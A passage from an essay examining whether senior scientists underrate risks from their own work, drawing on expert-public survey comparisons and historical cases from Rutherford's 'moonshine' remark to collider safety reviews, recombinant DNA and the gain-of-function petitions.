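Uncertainty is also different from worry. Suppose an engineer thinks the yearly chance of an accident is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50, with an average of 1 in 200, while a manager is sure that it is 1 in 200. Both would give the same best estimate in a survey. But the engineer has much more reason to pay for further tests, because they might show that the true figure is 1 in 50.

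### Whether the gap between experts and the public is real

Psychologists long believed that experts judge risks more calmly and accurately than the public. Much of the support for this belief came from research in the late 1970s by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, who compared several groups of ordinary Americans with 15 experts on risk. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that 15 people from varied professions could hardly be experts on all 30 hazards they rated, which ranged from nuclear power to skiing. Sjöberg did not deny that experts often give low ratings to hazards within their own area of responsibility, but disputed the idea that their ratings simply followed the facts.

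In 2001 Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies comparing experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judged risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the two groups also differed in social and demographic characteristics known to affect how people judge risk.

Some surveys of toxicologists have this problem. In the Canadian survey, 76.7 per cent of the toxicologists were men. Suppose that 40 per cent of women and 25 per cent of men call a hazard high-risk, whether or not they are toxicologists. Then 32.5 per cent of a public that is half female would do so, but only 28.5 per cent of the toxicologists, a four-point gap that has nothing to do with expertise. Education would probably widen the gap. Neil and colleagues found that men and more educated members of the public worried somewhat less about chemicals,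 and that graduates' answers were slightly closer to the toxicologists'.

Canadian toxicologists and the public differed by more than 20 points on 17 of the 26 statements that both groups answered. Three of the 26 were about how the amount of a chemical affects its danger, which toxicologists study and most other people don't, and the public's answers to these gave much less weight to the amount. But the toxicologists answered by post in 1993 and the public by telephone in 1992, which may also have affected the answers.

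Later surveys addressed the criticism that samples were small better than the criticism that groups were unmatched. Scheufele and colleagues mention a Swiss comparison that had only 46 experts, chosen for convenience, and their own survey had nearly eight times as many. But only 39.5 per cent of the scientists and 30.6 per cent of the public they approached replied. If worried people were more likely to reply in one group than in the other, a larger sample would not correct the resulting bias.

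Comparing one group of scientists with another avoids some of these problems, since both groups are highly educated. To measure own-field discounting directly, a researcher would ask scientists in two fields to rate the hazards of both. Suppose chemists rate chemical risks at 3 out of 10 and radiation risks at 5, while radiation scientists rate chemical risks at 5 and radiation risks at 3. Each group rates its own field's risks lower than the other group does, and neither group gives lower ratings overall. If the chemists had rated both at 3, they might just be less worried about risk in general.

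### Age and years in the field

Of the surveys covered here, only the one on nuclear waste reports a regression coefficient for age. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues examined how each of several characteristics was related to 907 scientists' average rating of the risks of storing and moving the waste, holding the others constant. Higher numbers on their scale meant less risk, and the standardized coefficient for age was 0.141, which was statistically significant. A scientist who was one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) older than an otherwise similar scientist therefore rated the risk 0.141 standard deviations lower, on average.

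That effect is modest. If the standard deviation was 12 years for age and 0.9 points for the risk rating, a scientist 24 years older than a colleague would rate the risk about a quarter of a point lower on a five-point scale (2 × 0.141 × 0.9). The average gap between the scientists and the public on the same three questions was about 0.86 points, more than three times as large.

Older members of the general public and of business associations were also less worried (the age coefficients were 0.094 and 0.127), so becoming a senior scientist probably had little to do with older scientists' lower concern. Age made no detectable difference among environmentalists or state legislators.

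The regression controlled for income, education, knowledge of radiation, trust in various organizations and opinions on the environment, but not for sex, discipline or employer. In 1990, when the project conducted its telephone interviews, older scientists were probably more likely to be men, and may also have been more likely to be physicists or to work for federal laboratories. Each of these traits was associated with lower estimates of risk in the surveys that measured it. The regression also controlled for some opinions that are close to the risk rating itself, such as whether the only solution is to stop producing waste. If age affects those opinions, the age coefficient leaves out part of age's influence.

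Part of the difference could also be a cohort effect. A scientist aged 60 in 1990 was a student around 1950, when nuclear power was still a hope for the future, while one aged 35 was a student around the time of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station.

The other surveys offer less evidence. Kvakkestad and colleagues found no significant effect of age on scientists' views of GM crops, but reported no coefficient. With only 56 scientists in the analysis, they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one for nuclear waste. Scheufele and colleagues chose the most highly cited nanotechnology researchers and left out students because their addresses were hard to find. Their results show that established scientists can worry about their own field, but not whether newcomers worried more.

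One result for experience points the other way. Slovic and colleagues gave the British toxicologists a summary of four animal studies of an unnamed chemical and asked how strong the evidence was that it caused cancer. Those with more years of experimental work tended to rate the evidence as stronger. The correlation was 0.19, so experience accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation, and it was not adjusted for employer.

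Experienced toxicologists may have been better at spotting the signs of cancer, or more inclined to see them. An American government panel had already judged the four studies, but only eight of the British respondents agreed with all four of its judgments.

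## Cases where leading researchers judged a new hazard to be small

Surveys record how dangerous scientists think something is, but they rarely show whether they were right. For some older disputes, historians know the outcome. Eminent people were wrong about atomic energy and about X-rays in pregnancy. Physicists dismissed the ideas that a nuclear explosion might burn the atmosphere and that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, and almost all later physicists agree with them.

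### Rutherford's moonshine

At a meeting of the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford reviewed a quarter of a century of work on splitting atoms. Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, was 62, a Nobel laureate and head of the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. The next day's *Times* quoted him as saying that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power "was talking moonshine".

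At a meeting in 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from splitting atoms, and much of the evidence supported him. Physicists in Cambridge had just begun to split light atoms with beams of protons. Each split released far more energy than the proton had carried, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used much more energy than it released. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, defends the remark as reasonable for that method. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), *Nature*'s account of the meeting, the discussion also covered the neutron, discovered the year before, as a promising tool for research. Nobody yet knew of a nucleus that would release more neutrons than it absorbed.

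Reports differ on what Rutherford said about atomic energy in 1933. In one version, he limited his judgment to present means and knowledge. In another, quoted in an editors' footnote to Leo Szilard's memoirs, he thought physicists were "not likely ever to be able" to control atomic energy on a commercial scale. The first version was right at the time, but the second was wrong within a decade.

Rutherford may not have believed his own public dismissal of atomic energy. *Advent calendar #23* quotes the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played down atomic energy to delay it. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes Rutherford as afraid that people would release this energy before they had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford recognized the danger and hid it, so this famous case is not an example of a senior scientist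 discounting a risk. The argument is hard to test, because Rutherford would have said the same thing in public whether he was sceptical or frightened.

The incumbency explanation doesn't fit Rutherford well, whether it rests on financial interest or lifelong conservatism. A laboratory director who wanted money had good reason to promise limitless power, and Rutherford did the opposite. At the Association's previous Leicester meeting, in 1907, he was the younger man defending the transmutation of atoms against Lord Kelvin, who told a critic that he had read Rutherford's book on radioactivity and remained unconvinced.

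### Szilard's answer

Szilard, a 35-year-old Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Berlin, read about the speech in a London newspaper. He recalls in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968) that he thought it over while walking through the city, and that an idea came to him as he crossed Southampton Row. If a neutron could split an atom of some element and the split released two more neutrons, those two could split two more atoms, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ splits, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

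Szilard was new to nuclear physics, as Kuhn would have expected. He had also read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which describes a war with atomic bombs, and so saw the chain reaction as a danger from the start. In 1934 he applied for a patent on it, which he later assigned to the British Admiralty because that was the only way to keep it secret.

Other physicists showed little interest. Those Szilard approached included G. P. Thomson, who was 41, and Patrick Blackett, who was about Szilard's age. Blackett told Szilard to expect no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. The evidence makes their indifference easier to understand. Szilard's first candidate, beryllium, had looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong, and it turned out to be stable. On 21 December 1938, after years of failure, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That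 same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard heard in January and cancelled the withdrawal.

For five years, the alarm was based on a sound principle, but no one knew of a material that would sustain a chain reaction. A physicist who thought the danger unlikely in 1934 was not ignoring evidence. But the possible harm was enormous, and Szilard wanted only about £2,000 to test the elements one by one.

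### Fermi's ten per cent

In early 1939 Leo Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about the possibility that splitting uranium released neutrons, so that Germany would not learn of it. He asked Isidor Rabi to pass this on to Enrico Fermi, who had just won the Nobel Prize and moved to Columbia University. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask what he meant, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it. The story comes from Szilard's memoirs, and people now retell it in arguments about artificial intelligence, as in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It.

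Fermi's estimate of a ten per cent chance of a chain reaction may have been fair. Nobody had yet measured the neutrons, and even if they existed, other atoms would absorb many of them. The chain reaction's later success doesn't by itself show that the estimate was wrong. If Fermi made a mistake, it was giving the possibility too little priority. A one-in-ten chance of a weapon that could decide a war justified some secrecy, even though the secrecy would probably prove pointless.

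Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

Fermi changed his view when the evidence came in. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in an experiment that took one afternoon, and Fermi's group found them too. Fermi still wanted to publish, but he accepted the majority's wish to wait, until Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published first. He then led the team that produced the first chain reaction, in December 1942. Others were slower to change their view. *Don't Worry* discusses an article from about two years before the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, that dismissed the danger of runaway chain reactions in uranium.

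Age does not explain this case, since Fermi was 37 and Szilard and Rabi were both 40. Fermi was the most eminent of the three and also knew the most about neutrons, so the case cannot separate the effect of eminence from that of expertise.

### X-rays in pregnancy

In the 1950s British doctors often X-rayed pregnant women to measure the pelvis or see how the baby was lying. Most specialists assumed that such small doses did no harm. Alice Stewart, a physician in Oxford, was looking for the causes of a rise in childhood leukaemia. With a grant of £1,000, she arranged for public health doctors across England and Wales to interview mothers whose children had died of cancer before the age of ten, and to ask mothers of healthy children the same questions.

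Stewart and colleagues published their first results in *The Lancet* in 1956. Of 547 mothers whose children had died, 85 reported an X-ray of the abdomen during the pregnancy, against 45 of 547 in the comparison group. The odds of an X-ray were about twice as high among mothers whose children had died (85/462 divided by 45/502 is 2.05). They reported similar results in a fuller paper in the *British Medical Journal* in 1958.

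Critics raised two serious objections. A mother who has lost a child may search her memory harder than other mothers and so report more X-rays. Doctors may also have X-rayed women whose pregnancies were already going wrong, in which case the X-ray would be a sign of trouble and not its cause.

The most damaging reply came from William Court Brown, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in 1960. Doll and Hill were the best-known epidemiologists in Britain because of their work linking smoking to lung cancer. To avoid relying on memory, the three used hospital records to trace 39,166 children whose mothers had been X-rayed while pregnant. Nine of the children had died of leukaemia, compared with 10.5 expected at ordinary death rates.

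The study was strong evidence against the doubling of risk that Stewart had reported, but only weak evidence against a smaller increase. If X-rays doubled the risk, the researchers should have found about 21 deaths, and would find nine or fewer by chance in less than one in 300 such studies. If X-rays raised the risk by 40 per cent, the expected number was about 14.7, and they would find nine or fewer in about one in 12.

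The smaller effect turned out to be about right. In 1962 Brian MacMahon of Harvard published a study of 734,243 children born in hospitals in the north-eastern United States. He also used hospital records, and found that cancer deaths were about 40 per cent more common among children whose mothers had been X-rayed during pregnancy. Evidence on twins later weakened the other objection. Doctors X-rayed most twin pregnancies simply because there were two babies, yet X-rayed twins also had more cancer. A 1985 study in Connecticut put their risk at 2.4 times that of twins who had not been X-rayed, although it had few cases and a wide margin of error.

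From 1970 onwards, doubters cited evidence from about 1,300 Japanese children who had been in the womb when the atomic bombs fell. Only one died of cancer in the first ten years of life, which was close to the normal rate. American professional bodies did not advise against routine pelvic X-rays in pregnancy until the 1970s, when ultrasound was starting to replace them. General acceptance therefore took roughly twenty years from Stewart's first article, and a few epidemiologists still questioned the causal link in the late 1990s.

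In 1997 Doll and Richard Wakeford reviewed the evidence and concluded that a dose of about 10 milligrays, typical of the old examinations, does increase the risk of childhood cancer. They estimated the extra risk at about 6 per cent per gray. At 10 milligrays, a hundredth of a gray, that is about 0.06 per cent, or one additional cancer for every 1,700 or so pregnancies X-rayed. No doctor could have noticed so small an effect in their own practice. An obstetrician who had ordered 500 X-rays and seen no harm had learned almost nothing about the danger, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition suggest.

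Stewart was 49 when the first article appeared, held a senior post at Oxford and was six years older than Doll, so this was not a case of old incumbents against a young critic. Obstetricians and radiologists did have a stake, since admitting harm would have meant admitting that they had caused children's deaths, and their reluctance fits the incumbency explanation. Doll and Hill had no such stake. Doll and Court Brown had themselves shown in 1957 that X-ray treatment for a spinal disease caused leukaemia, so they were hardly defenders of radiation. They seem to have trusted a good study too far, and their reputation probably led other people to do the same.

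Doll's later change of view counts against Planck's principle, which holds that new scientific ideas win acceptance mainly as their opponents die. Doll had been the leading sceptic, but at the age of 84 he helped to settle the question in the idea's favour.

### Setting fire to the air

The physicist Edward Teller raised a much larger danger at a Berkeley meeting on atomic bomb design in the summer of 1942. The bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse their neighbours, until the whole atmosphere had burned. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be the bomb project's scientific director, took the problem to Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago. Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer thought further experiments were necessary to rule it out.

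Hans Bethe, who became head of the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere was very low. Bethe was 36, and Edward Teller, who also studied the danger, was 34. Both were young but already distinguished. They had a stake in the project because they believed Germany might build the bomb first. No one measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first test in July 1945, even though Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted more experiments.

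Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the reasoning in a classified report in 1946, a year after the test. They compared how fast a region of hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy.

Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and break up into magnesium and a fast helium nucleus, releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Nobody knew how often this would happen, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They treated each nucleus as a target of its full geometrical size and assumed that two nuclei would react whenever they touched.

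On the side of losses, the hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and electrons that swerve past nuclei give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller defined a "safety factor":

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain.

A fire can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. Even on assumptions that exaggerated the danger, the lowest ratio of energy loss to energy gain was about 1.6. The ratio shrank as the temperature rose and reached this minimum just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

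The margin was only 1.6, but no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. The hot region has to be large enough to stop the fast particles from fusion before they escape. A ball of air with a radius of 57 metres contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei, and heating them to 10 MeV would take roughly 6 × 10³² MeV. A kilogram of uranium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if every atom splits, so heating the ball would take about 1,200 tonnes. The 1945 test bomb, with a yield of about 20 kilotons, split roughly one kilogram. In a larger fireball, X-rays would also cool the air by colliding with hot electrons and carrying off still more energy.

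Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still saw a "distant probability" that some more complicated way of burning might keep itself going, and thought further work was highly desirable. In the early 1950s the Oak Ridge laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates. Wiescher and Langanke report that the measured rates were lower than those assumed in 1946, and that real explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees. The later measurements are the main reason to believe the physicists were right that the danger was small.

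The most famous estimate of the risk has no calculation behind it. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. According to Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Hans Bethe later said that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, could find nothing in the 1946 report that would let anyone derive a probability.

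Compton's remark suggests that one leading physicist thought the project should accept at most about a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth. With a world population of roughly 2.3 billion in 1945, that chance amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

In 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the question by repeating the three-in-a-million figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's reply that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Bethe was an eminent insider contradicting an outsider, and he was right. Expertise was a sound basis for settling the dispute, because a specialist could point out several physics mistakes in Dudley's letter.

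### Colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was finishing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a lump of a hypothetical kind of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the danger. They were Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss, Wit Busza, who led one of the experiments planned for the machine, and Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize. A separate group that included Alvaro de Rújula of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote its own analysis.

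Both groups had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets do not exist, and both also used evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years in collisions like those at RHIC. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have been destroyed by now. The CERN group made a similar argument from the rate at which stars explode.

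An argument of this kind gives an upper limit on a risk, not an estimate of it. If natural collisions equivalent to 50,000 RHIC programmes have occurred without a disaster, the chance of disaster per programme is unlikely to be much more than 1 in 50,000, but it could be zero. Kent stresses this and adds that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct.

The limits also depend on assumptions, such as how fast a strangelet would be moving and whether it would survive its journey into the Moon. Busza and colleagues therefore calculated three limits for the planned ten years of running. After Kent's criticism they published a revised version with tighter figures. The last column multiplies the revised limit by the world population of 6 billion, as Kent does:

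| Assumptions | Limit in the first version | Limit in the revised version | Expected deaths at the revised limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least cautious | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Intermediate | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Most cautious | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues wrote that the limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent thought no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure, and suspected that Busza and colleagues had been confused.

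The CERN group made a similar mistake. Their main upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 50 million over ten years, and they concluded that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At that limit, running it for so long would carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. Multiplying the limit by the number of people on Earth gives an expected toll of 120 deaths for the ten-year programme. Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the limit alone could not justify running it. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd".

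Kent compared the limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which require further reductions in risk until the most exposed people, usually a small group, have less than a one in a million chance of serious harm per year. Scaling that standard from about five deaths to 6 billion gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 1 in 10¹⁵ per year. Counting future generations would make it stricter.

These objections concern how the physicists reasoned about risk, not whether strangelets exist. In the revised version, Busza and colleagues dropped the reassuring phrases, declined to name an acceptable limit on risk and based their case on theory. Kent accepted that this might be defensible, but understood that the US government had authorized the experiments partly because of the first version. Kent also knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to obtain approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website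 still directed readers to the first version. Kent wanted future reviews to agree on acceptable risk limits in advance and to include experts with no stake in the experiment.

RHIC began colliding nuclei in 2000, and CERN's larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), followed in 2009. The main fear about the LHC was that it would create microscopic black holes. CERN's reviewers argued that the machine would probably not make any, that any it did make would evaporate at once, and that if they did not evaporate, similar ones created by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

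### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the LHC to show how far a possible flaw in a safety argument can raise the risk. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The chance that the argument is flawed and a disaster happens is then one in a million, so the overall chance of disaster is about a thousand times the report's figure.

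Ord and colleagues argue that one in 1,000 is an optimistic estimate of the chance that a report is flawed. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, and about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. To estimate the chance of a flaw in a particular report, Ord and colleagues suggest asking separately whether its theory is adequate, its model fits the problem and its arithmetic is correct.

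When a calculated probability is tiny, the real risk depends mainly on how reliable the calculation is. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Even if the chance of a flaw in the calculation were one in a million, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were one in a billion, the overall probability would be 10⁻¹⁵, which is 10²⁵ times Mangano's figure.

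Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated chance is almost zero, accounting for nearly any error raises it, because it can hardly go lower. They were answering the objection that uncertainty could just as well lower the estimate as raise it.

A more serious difficulty is estimating P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues used one in 1,000 in their example and admit that this term is even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. If a reviewer of the atmospheric calculation had made an arithmetic error, it would be strange to conclude that the air had a one in 1,000 chance of burning, because there would still be other reasons to think it could not burn. If the chance is set at one in a billion instead, the extra term in the example falls to one in a trillion, and the report's own figure again accounts for most of the total risk. The choice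 of this number can therefore make almost any experiment look dangerous or safe.

To guard against a flawed argument, Ord and colleagues propose using several independent ones. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The safety arguments for RHIC were not fully independent. Kent notes that the limits from the Moon relied on theoretical assumptions, so a mistake in the theory could undermine both arguments.

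The physicists who reviewed the colliders were very probably right that the machines were safe. But some of them explained it badly, treated a 1 in 10,000 limit as reassuring, and corrected themselves only after an outsider to the review complained. Their stake in the machines may have made them less careful in arguing for safety, though Kent offered a more charitable explanation, that physicists are not trained in risk analysis.

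### Remembered errors and forgotten successes

Two wrong dismissals and two right ones do not mean that leading scientists are wrong half the time, because wrong dismissals are more likely to be remembered. People retell the story of Rutherford calling atomic power "moonshine" because he was so wrong, but they rarely write about a professor who correctly told a student that a reagent was harmless.

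Suppose leading scientists dismissed 1,000 alarms and were wrong about 20. If historians remember half of the errors and one in a hundred of the correct dismissals, they will remember about ten of each. The error rate among the remembered cases will be about 50 per cent, although the true rate is 2 per cent. The dismissals of fears about atmospheric ignition and particle colliders are among the few correct ones that people remember, probably because the feared outcome was the end of the world.

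Some errors are also missing from the record. Without Stewart's survey, the extra cancers would have stayed hidden among the ordinary ones, and the doctors who thought X-rays were safe would have looked right. Small, delayed or widely scattered harms are especially easy to miss, so the true rate of wrong dismissals could be higher than historians would guess, even after allowing for correct dismissals that have been forgotten. Researchers could estimate that rate only by listing every alarm raised in a field before anyone knew the outcome, and then following all of them. The list would have to include alarms that leading researchers raised themselves, as biologists did over recombinant DNA.

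Seniority in age went with a low estimate of the hazard only for Rutherford. Fermi and Bethe were in their thirties, and Stewart was older than Doll. Every case involved eminent people, some of whom were right and others wrong, so eminence can't distinguish them. It mattered more for its effect on others, as when people gave Doll and Hill's null result more weight than nine deaths could justify.

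The explanation that researchers discount risks because they have a stake in the work fits the obstetricians and radiologists best, and it may explain the careless reassurance over RHIC. It fits Rutherford badly, and the builders of the bomb had a huge stake but deliberately exaggerated the danger in their calculation. The kind of evidence behind each judgment separates the cases better than any of these explanations. Bethe relied on a physical mechanism that others could check and later measure. Fermi, the obstetricians and, if his remark is read broadly, Rutherford set a danger aside because there was no evidence for it, when nobody had yet done the experiment or survey that would have revealed it.

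## Cases where leading researchers raised the alarm themselves

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg asked biologists everywhere to put off several kinds of experiment, including one he had planned himself. Berg was 48 and ran a leading laboratory at Stanford University, so under the incumbency explanation he was unlikely to give a warning. In 2024 a group of 38 scientists, some of whom had spent years working towards mirror-image cells, warned that nobody should build them. In a dispute over laboratory-made influenza viruses, by contrast, most of the people closest to the work defended it.

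### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a junior biologist of about 30 at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, gave the first warning privately, telephoning Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg was annoyed at first, but he consulted colleagues, could not rule out the danger, and postponed the experiment.

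By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a method of joining DNA that many laboratories could copy. Scientists who heard about it at a conference that June voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and *Science* printed their letter in September. The academy asked Paul Berg for help. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg gathered seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974, and the group wrote an open letter.

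In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The group conceded that hardly anyone had measured the danger, so their request rested on possible harm.

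The signatories were eminent, though not old. James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, was 46, and David Baltimore, who won one the following year, was 36. Boyer and Cohen signed too, although they had developed the technique and stood to gain more from it than almost anyone. Stanford applied for a patent on it that November, and in 1976 Boyer helped found Genentech, one of the first companies to sell products made with it.

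Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the pause. TIME's *DOOMSDAY* found no such attempt at self-policing since 1939, when Szilard and a few other physicists tried to keep their work on uranium secret.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. Watson had turned against the pause by then and wanted to end it without elaborate rules. He later said publicly that signing the letter had been a mistake. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that any recommendations would harden into law. The participants still agreed almost unanimously that the containment for each experiment should match its risk. This meant using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976 the NIH turned these principles into binding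 rules for the researchers it funded.

Other eminent scientists thought the rules were too weak. Erwin Chargaff, whose chemical measurements had helped Watson find the structure of DNA, was 70 when he attacked the research in *Science* that year. George Wald, a Nobel laureate aged 69, opposed a planned laboratory at Harvard. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings and stopped some of the work for several months. Neither Chargaff nor Wald did gene-splicing. Historians often contrast Asilomar with Cambridge. *A Controversy On Tape* describes how Asilomar came to stand for self-regulation and strategic secrecy, and Cambridge for public participation.

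The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s, for good scientific reasons. Biologists already knew *E. coli* very well. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* calls it perhaps the best-understood species in the world. New studies also showed that the laboratory strain, K-12, survived poorly in the human gut. In 1979 NIH researchers reported that a mouse virus was far less infectious when they put its DNA into bacteria than in its natural form.

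But the people judging this evidence had more to lose than in 1974. By September 1978 Genentech and its partners had made human insulin in bacteria, and hundreds of laboratories depended on the technique. Biologists had also lobbied against bills in Congress that would have turned the rules into law. Both incumbency bias and better evidence would have led to looser rules at about the same time.

Evidence, rather than self-interest, may explain why most of the leading researchers who raised the alarm about gene splicing in 1974 changed their minds within five years. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in gut infections, many of whom had no gene-splicing laboratory to protect, largely agreed that E. coli K-12 could not turn into an epidemic germ by accident. Critics complained that the published summary made the agreement sound broader than it was. Since then nobody has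 traced an epidemic to a recombinant organism, so the fears of 1974 were probably excessive. If so, the leading researchers had overestimated a new risk from their own work.

### Making bird flu spread

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported making forms of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve this ability in nature. Scientists call such work "gain-of-function" research because it gives a pathogen a property it lacked.

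A US government advisory board first recommended that journals leave out some details of the experiments. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how the board's members, including the virologist Michael Imperiale, later had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all. In March 2012 the board supported publication, although six members voted against releasing Fouchier's revised paper in full.

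Thirty-nine influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had announced a voluntary pause in January. Unlike Berg when he called for a moratorium, they were mostly responding to other people's alarm. They defended the work as safe and important, and said they needed time to explain its benefits. They resumed in 2013, after agencies tightened the safety rules. That August, members of an NIH-funded network of influenza centres announced plans for similar experiments on another bird flu virus, H7N9.

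In 2014 a series of accidents with anthrax, smallpox and bird flu came to light at US government laboratories. On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group (2014) called for an end to the creation of new potential pandemic pathogens until the risks had been properly assessed. The group wrote that incidents with regulated pathogens were happening more than twice a week in American laboratories. Its 18 founders included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, the Nobel laureate Richard Roberts and Imperiale. Scientists for Science formed within weeks, arguing that the research was essential and the existing rules were sufficient. One of its founders, Paul Duprex, told CIDRAP (*Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*) that the Cambridge group's statement was one of several things that had prompted them to organize.

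Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, another founder of the Cambridge Working Group, used records of laboratory infections to estimate that each laboratory doing such work would have a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance each year of starting a pandemic. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would together have a 1 to 10 per cent chance of starting one. Fouchier replied that their estimate ignored the precautions in Rotterdam, such as vaccinated staff and sealed cabinets, and estimated that the risk there was close to zero.

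### Who signed which petition

Hundreds of scientists signed one petition or the other, which makes this the best-documented dispute of its kind. Edelmann, Moody and Light (2017), in *Disparate foundations of scientists' policy positions on contentious biomedical research*, matched 378 signatories to 19,257 of their publications. They used software to sort the publications into eight topics, and worked out who had collaborated with whom before the dispute. Then they estimated how well each of these predicted which petition a scientist had signed:

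| | Cambridge Working Group | Scientists for Science |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Pause the work | Continue under existing rules |
| Research topics that went with signing | Public health, evolutionary genetics, HIV vaccines and drugs, social aspects of health | Virology, immunology, and to a lesser degree cellular biochemistry |
| Best predictor of signing | Having collaborators who had signed | The scientist's own research topic |

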